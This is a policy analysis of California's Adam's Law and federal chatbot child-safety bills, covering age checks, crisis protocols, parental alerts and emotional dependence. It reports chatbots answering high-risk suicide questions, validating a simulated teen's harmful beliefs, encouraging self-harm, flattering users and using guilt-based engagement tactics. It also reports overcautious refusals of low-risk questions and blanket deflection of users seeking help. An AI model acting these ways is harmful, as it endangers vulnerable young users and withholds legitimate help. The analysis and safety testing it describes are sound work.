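
Adam's Law applies to companion chatbots, and nearly all its new duties protect children. The RAND survey also covered general-purpose chatbots and young adults.

### Which chatbots

A legislature can define a chatbot by how its maker sells it, what people use it for, or what it can do. California defines companion chatbots by what they can do. Section 22601 of the state's Business and Professions Code, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), describes a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It may do so by "exhibiting anthropomorphic features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Adam's Law uses the same definition.

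The section exempts bots used only for customer service, business operations, technical assistance, internal research, or "productivity and analysis related to source information". It also exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotions.

The definition clearly covers a role-play app such as Character.AI, because its characters exist to keep up a relationship with the user. The app would qualify as a video game only if its characters could not discuss mental health, self-harm or sex, or hold a conversation about anything outside the game.

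A general assistant such as ChatGPT is probably covered too, although OpenAI does not sell it as a companion. It replies in a human-like way and can draw on earlier conversations, and the productivity exemption applies only to bots that do nothing else. Legislators clearly had such products in mind, since Adam Raine was using ChatGPT. But a company could dispute the meaning of "including by", the words that introduce the human-like features and the lasting relationship. If these are only examples of how a chatbot meets social needs, ChatGPT is covered with or without a memory. If a chatbot must have both, a company that removed the memory might claim to be outside the law. A drafter who wants to cover general-purpose chatbots would do better to name them.

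Homework tools are harder to classify. A program that only answers questions about a chapter the pupil has uploaded fits the exemption for source information. A tutor that jokes, remembers the pupil's past marks and will chat about anything could well meet a pupil's social needs, and section 22601 has no exemption for education. Adam's Law exempts chatbots that colleges and universities provide solely for educational settings, but not those that schools provide.

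The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a bill that would put parents in control of minors' accounts, covers any chatbot that holds open-ended conversations, whether or not it is a companion. It exempts chatbots limited to an educational product that mainly gives information or instruction, which would spare schools a good deal of trouble. However, a pupil can tell a maths chatbot about wanting to die as easily as any other. A safer law would exempt homework tools from the rules on memory and relationships but still require them to respond to a crisis.

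Some exemptions depend on where a chatbot is offered rather than what it does. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026, compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law that Oregon had just passed. The bills closely resembled Oregon's, but all except Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots housed within another service. That exemption could cover companies like Meta and Google. Snap's My AI, one of the five products in RAND's questionnaire, is part of Snapchat, and many people come across Meta AI inside Instagram or WhatsApp. There is no obvious child-safety reason to regulate a conversation in a separate app but not the same conversation inside a social network.

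Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told Transformer that technology lobbyists give legislators complete bills and then use proxy groups to make it look as if the bills have local support. Google did not respond to questions about the exemptions or its part in the drafting. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The bills' similar wording suggests coordination but does not prove that Google wrote them.

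Google's policy paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for a federal law that would require disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, ban gamified rewards, and require a "pause-and-direct" protocol for queries about self-harm. These requirements would protect only people who use a chatbot the law covers.

Colorado, Georgia and Idaho had enacted three of the six bills by 23 June, according to *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker kept by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. Nebraska had folded its bill into another that became law, Hawaii's had passed both chambers, and Arizona's had been vetoed. Amendments may have removed some of the exemptions. One person involved in the Colorado talks told Transformer that this was possible there.

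The CHATBOT Act, as introduced, has a similar gap. It applies to a website or app that provides a chatbot "as its primary function", which seems to exclude My AI, since Snapchat is mainly for messaging. It also defines users as only those who register an account or create a profile, so it would not cover a teenager who uses a chatbot without logging in. In her ITIF report, Ambrose recommends clear definitions with exemptions. An exemption makes sense for a bot that tracks parcels, but much less for a general-purpose chatbot inside a larger app.

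### Which users

RAND's figures by age suggest that a rule for minors would miss about half of the 8.2 million people aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. If 8.2 million is 19.2% of the population in that age range, that population is about 42.7 million. The survey results imply that roughly 40% of them, or 17 million, were 18 to 21. Of those adults, 24.1%, or about 4.1 million, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The margin of error on the 24.1% alone gives a range of about 3.3 to 4.9 million. Some of these adults will have first asked while they were still under 18.

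For the other half, legislators have proposed a ban, access with safeguards, and parental choice.

The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to tell users of every age that they are not human and have no professional credentials. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, says companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to commit self-harm or violence.

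The Judiciary Committee approved the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), or GUARD Act, on 30 April 2026 and reported it to the full Senate on 11 May. The bill has 19 cosponsors from both parties but appears not to have had a floor vote. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a separate child safety measure that Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin had in the Senate's annual defence bill in mid-November, on lawsuits against platforms over sexual exploitation. If the GUARD Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

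One practical advantage of a ban is that a regulator can check whether a product admits minors more easily than whether it flatters them too much. But the ban's effect depends on how it defines a companion. A ban that used California's wording would probably keep minors off ChatGPT as well as Character.AI, and Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill because of this breadth. Under a narrow definition, a teenager shut out of Character.AI could role-play on ChatGPT instead. Civil liberties groups already call the GUARD Act's language overly broad. In 2026, New York enacted a more limited ban, which Public Citizen describes as covering companions for minors on social media platforms.

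Figueroa prefers to let teenagers keep using chatbots but change how the chatbots behave, and Adam's Law mostly takes this approach. By default, a child's chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications, and only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent chatbot behavior such as discouraging a child from talking to an adult about a safety concern.

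However, the law does not guarantee children access. An operator that excludes them avoids most of the duties, and its main remaining ones are to establish users' ages and publish how it does so. A company that earns little from teenagers may find it cheaper to exclude them than to comply. Companies could therefore still bring about the outcome Newsom wanted to avoid, one product at a time.

Adam's Law deletes the duties that SB 243 imposed for users known to be minors, including break reminders every three hours and measures against sexual content. California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, so the deletion would take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties do not start until 1 July 2027. Unless another law covers the six months in between, children seem likely to have fewer specific protections in early 2027 than they had in 2026.

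The CHATBOT Act would let parents decide whether a minor can use a chatbot. Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced it in April 2026 with one colleague from each party. A child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account. Companies would have to notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before a teenager aged 13 to 17 could create an account. They would also have to close teenagers' existing accounts that lacked parental consent. If a parent consented but did not set up a family account, the strictest settings would apply. A parent with a family account could read a full record of the minor's conversations.

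In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, the sponsors argue that parents should be in charge instead of technology companies. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) replies in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that the bill is a one-size-fits-all mandate. Ambrose calls the bill flawed but right to stress the role of parents. Her own version of parental choice does not require consent.

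Few users in the RAND survey had told a trusted adult about their chatbot use, so a consent rule would reveal it to many parents. In some families that might start a useful conversation. But a teenager whose trouble is at home would have to ask permission from the parent he is afraid of, who could then read what he wrote. If the rule required consent without giving parents the full record, he would have more privacy but would still have to ask that parent for permission.

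The Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act on 5 August. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, reported that the bill's prospects in the House were uncertain. The House had passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 in June, but Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, thought it was unlikely to pass the Senate. States have shown little interest in parental overrides. Public Citizen lists 12 state bills that would have restricted manipulative features for minors unless a parent consented, and none had become law by 23 June. Most other types of chatbot bills failed too, so this is weak evidence against parental overrides.

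### How a company learns a user's age

Any rule that treats minors differently needs age assurance, a method of establishing whether a user is a minor. These methods differ in how much they reveal about the user and how easily they go wrong.

In an ID check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and often takes a selfie. The company or a contractor checks that the document is genuine, compares the faces and reads the date of birth. This is the most reliable method for an adult who has a document, but it links a legal name to an account that may contain very private conversations.

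Age estimation uses software to guess a person's age from their face or from patterns of use, such as when they chat and what topics they raise. The company picks a cut-off and usually sends doubtful cases to an ID check. Most users don't have to show a document, but the guess is least useful for people close to 18, which is the legal threshold.

Under California's Assembly Bill 1043 (AB 1043), the Digital Age Assurance Act, whoever sets up a device enters the user's age or date of birth. When someone downloads and launches an app, the developer must request the user's age bracket from the operating system or app store, and then applies the matching rules. The developer receives the age bracket without the user's name, and one entry works for every app. But nobody verifies the age entered, and a shared tablet may have the wrong person's age on it.

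Operators under Adam's Law must try the AB 1043 signal first. If the signal does not provide an age, they rely on an age determination under the state's law on addictive social media feeds, Senate Bill 976 (SB 976). Chatbots that people open in a web browser may need this fallback because nobody downloads them.

Ambrose's proposed child flag is also a device setting, but it is optional. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for flagged users. Ambrose argues that chatbot companies would then not have to collect more personal information. But a child whose parent never switches on the flag would look like an adult to the app or website, and these may be the children with the least supervision.

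Small error rates in age estimation can affect a lot of people. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, one million of them minors, and its estimates are wrong 5% of the time in each direction. It will treat 50,000 minors as adults and 450,000 adults as minors. Nearly a third of the people it labels as minors will be adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. If the company tightens the cut-off so that it misses only 1% of minors, and this raises the error rate for adults to 15%, the chatbot will treat 10,000 minors as adults and 1.35 million adults as minors. Many of those adults will be 18 to 21, the age group most likely to have asked a chatbot for mental health advice.

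How much these mistakes matter depends on the rule. Under a ban, a 19-year-old whom the software mistakes for a 17-year-old loses access to the chatbot until she proves her age. Under Adam's Law, she gets a chatbot with less memory and shorter sessions. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult gets the same chatbot adults do, so stronger protections for adults reduce the harm from that error.

Adam's Law also lets an operator skip age checks and apply the child protections to everyone, including young adults. But the operator cannot change the parental default settings unless it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. An adult who wanted the chatbot to remember earlier conversations, or to talk for longer than the default limits allow, would still have to prove their age. Most companies with many adult customers will probably prefer the device signal.

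### Privacy, free speech and the courts

Some state bills avoid age checks by applying the child rules only when a company knows that a user is a minor. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Arizona's covered only account holders who were minors. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition calls such wording a "technical loophole", because a company can have strong reason to think a user is 14 without being told. Bagchi, by contrast, told Transformer that companies cannot verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive". His group fears that even Hawaii's wording could push companies into verifying ages or collecting too much data about behaviour.

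The CHATBOT Act tries to meet both objections. A company would count as knowing a user's age if a reasonable person in its position would have known, but it would not have to introduce age checks or collect new data about age. If it chose to collect data to comply, it could use them only for that purpose and keep them no longer than necessary. This approach is better for privacy than a universal ID check, but it also gives companies a reason not to look closely at who is using their product.

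The GUARD Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2025), goes much further. Its official title begins with a requirement that AI chatbots "implement age verification measures", so adults would have to prove their age to enforce a ban that does not apply to them. Molly Buckley of EFF, in a June essay collected in Techdirt's *age estimation* archive, objects to the age-checking infrastructure itself. She argues that legislators first promised to limit age checks to adult content, then extended them to wider categories of lawful speech once the systems existed. Using an age bracket sent by the device answers much of the privacy objection, since the chatbot company never sees a document, but not the fear that legislators will keep finding new uses for the signal.

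No court appears to have ruled on an age rule for chatbots yet. The closest cases concern pornography and social media, and they support different conclusions.

- In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed a state to require age verification for pornography sites. Most of what a chatbot tells a teenager is lawful for teenagers to read, so the ruling gives only limited support to a chatbot ban.
- In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *netchoice* archive, accuses the judges of relying on horror stories and ignoring evidence that the picture is more complicated.
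- The same month a federal judge blocked the age verification and parental consent rules in a Nebraska social media law as likely violations of the First Amendment. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports that he let stand a dashboard through which parents can monitor a minor's posts and messages.
- In August a judge declined to block California's SB 976. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, the judge regarded a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not as protected speech.

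Under the Nebraska judge's reasoning, the CHATBOT Act's consent requirement would be more likely to be struck down than its parental monitoring, although monitoring is more likely to deter a teenager from asking for help. The California ruling may not apply to chatbots, because a feed arranges posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot composes new sentences that a company could argue are the company's own speech.

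Rules about what a chatbot may discuss raise a further free speech problem, because a cautious company may stop its chatbot from discussing anything sensitive with minors. Adam's Law partly addresses this by stating that its limits on chatbot behaviour do not prohibit age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe circumstances.

The simplest way to avoid the dispute over age checks is to give everyone the protections that hardly inconvenience adults. California already does this with the AI notice and suicide protocol in SB 243, and Adam's Law keeps both for users of all ages. Virginia's Senate passed a bill in 2026 to curb emotional dependence among all users, and the legislature has carried it over to 2027. Legislators could then reserve age assurance for settings that many adults would resent, such as one that erases a chatbot's memory of them after every conversation.

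## Requiring a response when a young user is at risk of suicide

A crisis protocol is the set of steps a chatbot and its operator take when a user shows signs of being at risk of suicide or self-harm. SB 243 already requires one in California for users of every age, but it specifies little beyond a referral to a crisis service. Anyone drafting a fuller rule must make a choice at each of five steps.

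1. **Detect.** Software can look for explicit statements in single messages, follow a whole conversation, or carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. The more it reads, the more it catches and the more it intrudes.
2. **Respond.** The chatbot can shut the subject down with a standard message, or it can keep talking, ask about the user's intentions and withhold dangerous information.
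3. **Refer.** It can print a phone number, offer a button that places the call, or bring a human counsellor into the conversation.
4. **Alert a person.** That person could be an employee, a parent, another adult or the emergency services. The rule has to say how sure the operator must be first.
5. **Keep a record.** Somebody has to decide what the operator stores, for how long, and who may read it.

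Human clinicians do much the same. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the recommended practice: assess how severe and imminent the risk is, give crisis resources, connect high-risk patients to emergency services and encourage contact with parents or other trusted adults. Zuromski, Meagher and their two colleagues work at Crisis Text Line, one of the services to which chatbots refer people. They concede that the evidence is limited even for text-based crisis services staffed by humans, which reduce distress in the short term but have not been convincingly shown to reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

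### How chatbots respond to users at risk

In the best-known test, from August 2025, McBain and his colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinicians rated the risk of answering each one directly, from very low to very high. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) reports that the team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 answers.

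All three chatbots refused the very-high-risk questions every time, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. McBain called this "quite reassuring" in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). The results were less reassuring for high-risk questions, the next level down, which ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Gemini was too cautious, answering only a quarter of the very-low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics.

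Much of the same team repeated the test in March 2026 with newer models from five companies. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put each question 100 times to each consumer chatbot and 100 times to its underlying model through the application programming interface (API), which other developers use to build their own products. The percentages below cover the consumer versions and are calculated from the published counts for each question.

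| Consumer chatbot | Direct answers to very-high-risk questions | Direct answers to high-risk questions | Direct answers to a user who reports suicidal thoughts and asks for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6% | 41% | 95% |
| Claude | 0% | 61% | 100% |
| Gemini | 14% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok | 3% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama | under 1% | 38% | 90% |

A lower figure is usually safer in the first two columns, but a higher one is usually safer in the last, because a direct answer to that question is advice to get help. A rule that rewarded refusal alone would have put Grok near the top, since it gave the fewest direct answers to high-risk questions. But Grok also deflected every user who asked for advice. Some of those deflections may have included a crisis number, because the researchers counted a referral with no other advice as an indirect answer.

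ChatGPT improved on high-risk questions, answering 41% directly (61% through the API), down from 78%. Results on very-high-risk questions were slightly worse than in 2025, when the chatbots answered none directly, but 125 of the 138 direct answers were to a single question, which Gemini answered 83 times out of 100.

The gap between the consumer versions and the API matters more for rule-makers. The models directly answered 24.8% of very-high-risk questions through the API, compared with 4.6% in the consumer versions. Claude directly answered none in its consumer version and almost half through the API. Much of the protection evidently comes from safeguards that companies add to their own products, and a game or homework app built on the same model doesn't automatically get them. California places the duty on the operator, which in that case is the app's developer and may be a small firm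 with no clinical expertise. Rule-makers could also require model makers to supply a working crisis safeguard with the API.

Cantor and colleagues tested only single messages, but teenagers tend to reveal suicidal thoughts indirectly and gradually. Zuromski and colleagues conclude that chatbots do markedly worse with such disclosures. In one study they review, chatbots responded inappropriately to indirect hints at least 20% of the time. In tests with simulated teenagers, companion chatbots generally did worse than general-purpose ones and made fewer referrals.

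Newer tests use whole conversations. For *DistressBench* (2026), researchers at the data company Scale AI scored 25 leading models on 718 conversations in which clinicians wrote the user's side. A model's score is the weighted share of the clinicians' criteria that its reply meets. The best model scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%, while replies written by clinicians scored 98.7%. Models scored lower in conversations with several turns (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%).

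In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one of the steps towards help that the clinicians had specified. Better detection won't fix these omissions, so a rule needs to cover referral separately.

A reply that includes a referral can still be harmful. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes long conversations between four chatbots and a simulated teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked her about suicidal intent in their first reply, but their rates of "high-intensity harm" were still 8–12% and 10–23%, respectively. An inspector who only counted referrals would have passed one reply from Grok 4.3 that gave two crisis lines but also validated the girl's harmful beliefs about herself.

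All of these users were invented. None of the studies that Zuromski and colleagues review examined real conversations between young people and chatbots, and none of the evaluation frameworks they discuss was designed specifically for young people. Existing safety benchmarks for young users include YouthSafe and SproutBench. *SAFE-Teen*, published in November 2026, cites both and evaluates chatbots on adolescents' mental health conversations.

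Teenagers' own accounts are more alarming than the tests. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as encouragement, so the figure is not a failure rate. But it would be surprising if everyone who reported encouragement were mistaken.

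OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline at the first mention of suicide, but after many messages offer an answer that went against its safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one remedy, "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT consults them only where there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 39% across separate conversations. It does not give the starting rate, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

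Adam's Law turns off a child's chatbot memory by default, but it does not rule out such notes because its definition of memory excludes "information necessary to ensure the child's safety". Other legislatures that restrict memory should copy that exception.

### What the Raine and Setzer cases can prove

Two deaths did more than any test of chatbots to bring about laws requiring crisis protocols. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. According to Zuromski and colleagues, the chatbot discussed suicide with him extensively and never encouraged him to speak to his family or a professional. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

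AP's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries* (2025) notes that Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, the day McBain's first test came out. They hold ChatGPT responsible for his death. OpenAI denies this, and said in its response to the suit that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court appears to have ruled on what caused either death.

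Transcripts can prove what a chatbot wrote, so they can show that a safeguard failed or never existed. If OpenAI's count is right, they also show that a chatbot can repeat a referral a hundred times without anyone acting on it, which is a good argument for the fourth step of a protocol, alerting a person.

Transcripts cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, and two deaths, or even twenty, cannot establish how often chatbots contribute to suicide. About 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023. When a large part of the population uses chatbots, some of those who die will have used one, whether or not it harmed them. Some users also report that chatbots helped them. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which 3% of adult students who used an AI companion said that it had stopped them from attempting suicide, but these reports also cannot show what would have happened without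 the chatbot. The researchers know of no study that has tracked young users over time to see whether chatbots raise or lower their risk.

A legislature can require a crisis protocol without first settling whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death, which is a question for a jury. It is enough that chatbots sometimes respond dangerously and that a basic duty to respond well places little burden on users. Stronger steps, such as contacting a parent, have drawbacks, so the missing evidence matters when deciding whether to require them.

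### What Adam's Law requires

From 1 July 2027, an operator that lets children use a companion chatbot in California must have a documented crisis response protocol. As enacted, Adam's Law requires the protocol to reduce any material risk that the chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm to a child. The protocol must include timely support within the service and a clear referral to a hotline or similar resource.

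A stronger duty applies if the operator determines that there is "a credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The operator must then take at least one of two actions:

- If the child's account is connected to a parent's, notify the parent as soon as practicable, provided that this does not risk a threat of serious harm to the child. The operator must also tell the child that it is notifying the parent.
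- Give the child streamlined access to 988 or an equivalent helpline, or a direct connection to one through the child's device.

An operator can therefore comply without ever contacting a parent in these cases. A California State Senate press release from the legislators behind the bill gives a different impression, listing "provisions requiring notice to a parent" where there is a credible threat. News reports that parents must always receive an alert are also mistaken. That description is closer to an earlier draft, which, according to a California Legislature analysis, called for notice within 12 hours when a connected child's account showed a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered.

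A separate section applies after a child has died or seriously self-harmed. If an operator knows of the death or self-harm "based on" the child's conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable, unless it has already done so. It must also keep any conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years, and must not delete the account during that time.

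Several details of this wording could cause trouble:

- The stronger duty begins when the operator "determines" that a threat exists. The text does not say how hard the operator must look, or whether a human must review the case, so a company that detects less will owe less.
- The duty to keep records also applies after an operator has notified a parent of an imminent threat, but apparently not after it has chosen the helpline instead. An investigator would then find a record of some near misses and not of others.
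- The exception for a child whom notification might endanger appears only in the rule on imminent threats. It is missing from the rule on known self-harm, although a child who has survived may still live with an abusive parent.
- "Based on" the conversations could mean that the operator learned of the harm from them, or that they caused it. The second reading would let an operator wait until somebody had proved causation.

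Families can sue over a failure to maintain the crisis protocol if the child suffered actual harm. Only public prosecutors can enforce the section on known self-harm.

### How many alerts would be false

Suicidal crises are rare among a chatbot's users in any one week, which makes accurate alerts hard. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, across all ages, 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.

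Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has one million young users and that 1,500 of them (0.15%) are at risk in a given week. Its detector flags 90% of the users at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 99% of the others (its specificity). It would flag 1,350 of the users at risk and miss 150. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts, or about 12%, would be correct.

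The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time. In the last row, employees review every alert and dismiss 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones.

| Assumption | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | At-risk users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| Specificity of 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% | 150 |
| Only 0.015% at risk | 135 | about 10,000 | 1% | 15 |
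| Human review of each alert | 1,215 | about 1,000 | 55% | 285 |

The third row may be closest to California's test, because imminent threats must be rarer than signs of possible intent. Human review helps a great deal, but it requires strangers to read thousands of private conversations. Reviewing 11,335 cases a week at five minutes each would take about 24 full-time employees.

The errors also add up over time. If a detector wrongly flagged a random 1% of users each week, it would flag about 41% of all users at least once in a year. Real errors would probably cluster on the same people, perhaps those who write dark fiction or joke about death, so the detector would wrongly flag fewer teenagers but flag some of them repeatedly.

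The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. Most people would find an unneeded hotline number a minor annoyance, but an unneeded message to a parent can start a frightening scene at home or reveal something the teenager had good reason to keep private. A protocol should therefore refer users to a hotline on slight evidence and alert parents only on strong evidence. Adam's Law broadly does this, since it requires parental notice or a helpline connection only for a credible and imminent threat.

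*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review of 11 studies, finds that chatbots agree adequately with experts when risk is very low or very high but consistently fail to distinguish intermediate levels, where the judgement is hardest.

### Whether to alert parents

OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025 and described them in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). A parent and teenager must first agree to link their accounts. If software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, they contact the parent by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI accepts that some alarms will be false and thinks it is "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

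The alert system may not be reliable yet. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after linking, so most of the tests had probably ended too early. That delay is a weakness if a parent links the accounts because they are worried about their child that evening.

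The best argument for alerts comes from the RAND survey, in which 63.3% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. If one of them is in danger, the operator may be the only one who can find out. An alert could bring in a parent who can stay with the child, remove dangerous items and arrange treatment. If the chatbot only gives a phone number, the child has to seek help alone and may be in no state to do so. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. The chatbots had referred them to a crisis line, but none of them had used one, and some had found the referral distressing.

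The same 63.3% can support the opposite conclusion. Some of these young people may confide in a chatbot because it does not report to anyone. Zuromski and colleagues name fear of parental notification as one barrier that keeps suicidal young people from seeking help. Canca, an expert quoted by Northeastern Global News, doubts that any teenager would willingly choose a chatbot that might report a conversation to their parents. A teenager who learns of the alerts could refuse to link the accounts, create another one, switch to a product with fewer safeguards, or keep using the chatbot but stop mentioning suicide, which would remove the signal the alerts depend on.

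No published study appears to have measured how often an alert led to care, or how many teenagers stopped using a chatbot or stopped confiding in it after learning that alerts existed. The RAND survey did not collect people's reasons, so it cannot answer either question.

Alerts are also likely to miss many of the teenagers they are meant for. They work only on linked accounts, and a teenager who hides his chatbot use from his parents is unlikely to accept an invitation to link. Adam's Law tries to increase linking by making operators promote parental controls and by locking a child's default settings until a parent's account is linked. A teenager who wants more than the default two hours a day would then have a reason to link. But he would have to accept that his parents might be alerted if he seems at risk of suicide, and the law requires the operator to tell him this.

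Letting the teenager choose the adult might avoid part of the problem. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was exploring a way for teenagers to name a trusted emergency contact, with parental oversight. A grandparent or school counsellor could serve where a parent would make things worse, and the operator would have to guess less often from a transcript whether a home is safe. Zuromski and colleagues report that research has not adequately addressed how a chatbot could identify unsafe homes. California's law mentions only parents, a term that includes legal guardians.

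A chatbot could also go beyond giving a crisis line number and connect the user to a human counsellor in real time, a "warm handoff" that Zuromski and colleagues propose studying. This would involve a person without telling the teenager's family, but it requires enough counsellors to answer. Like parental alerts, its effect on young chatbot users is untested.

On present evidence, a legislature has good grounds to require referral and a direct connection to a crisis line for every user. The case for compulsory parental alerts is weaker, and California was right to leave operators a choice. Operators already hold much of the data that would show which option works better: how many users tap through to a helpline, how many alerts a reviewer confirms, and how many teenagers unlink their accounts or stop using the chatbot afterwards. A legislature would learn much more about whether anyone got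 help if it asked for those figures as well as the count of crisis referrals that SB 243 requires.

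## Limiting emotional dependence on chatbots

A teenager can come to depend on a chatbot without being in danger, and a crisis protocol would not detect that dependence. Figueroa's main demand is for the law to make companies design chatbots to limit it. A chatbot taking the place of other people and its being hard to give up are separate problems that need different evidence.

### How dependence could develop

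Dependence can develop from routine use, according to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026). Someone with a practical question might mention a worry, get a kinder answer than expected and come back with the next worry. A chatbot is always available and consistently supportive, while friends are sometimes busy or distracted, so each comparison favours the chatbot a little more. JCOTS cites a six-month qualitative study that observed a similar shift from tasks to intimacy and called it "relational drift".

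Chatbots' memory of past conversations strengthens teenagers' attachment to them. On a podcast from the journal Health Affairs (2026), Figueroa said this memory makes teenagers feel that the chatbot knows them in a way other people may not. A teenager who has spent several months telling a chatbot about her family would also have to start from the beginning with a counsellor.

Chatbots tend to agree with users partly because of how companies train the models. People compare possible answers, and the company trains the model towards the ones they prefer. People tend to prefer being agreed with, and *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) traces sycophancy at least partly to such preference data. Companies may also design features to increase engagement. JCOTS lists follow-up questions, rewards for daily logins, and chatbots that say they will miss a user who is trying to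 leave. It adds that these features can do harm even if nobody intended it, and that some have good uses, since follow-up questions can also help people learn.

Dependence on chatbots can have emotional effects even without a companion app. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found such effects even though very few participants used chatbots for companionship.

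### What young people say

Figueroa told Health Affairs that she held interviews and focus groups with about 50 teenagers over the previous year. They liked that chatbots were free, did not judge them and gave advice that felt personal, but some worried about becoming dependent. One said that without AI they would probably be more comfortable speaking up about their feelings. Others had noticed that chatbots told them what they wanted to hear, and said they would rather be challenged.

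Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) draws on conversations with 30 people aged 14 to 22. They turned to chatbots to avoid burdening friends, to keep secrets safe, to feel understood, to get an instant reply, to hear a neutral opinion and to get more concrete advice than their parents gave.

Several young people described something close to replacing human contact with chatbots. One young woman now goes to ChatGPT before people because she does not want to wait days for a text back. Another young adult became irritated when friends replied more slowly than the chatbot. A teenage girl asked why anyone used to constant agreement would talk to somebody who might disagree.

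Others used a chatbot to get on better with people. One young woman asked it whether she was in the wrong in a conflict because she thought her friends would take her side. Participants also asked how to approach a difficult conversation at work and how to word an email to a grieving friend. One young adult had confided in a friend about a partner until the friend went through a break-up and could not bear to hear about it. The young adult then confided in a chatbot instead, which replaced the friend in that role but may have spared the friendship.

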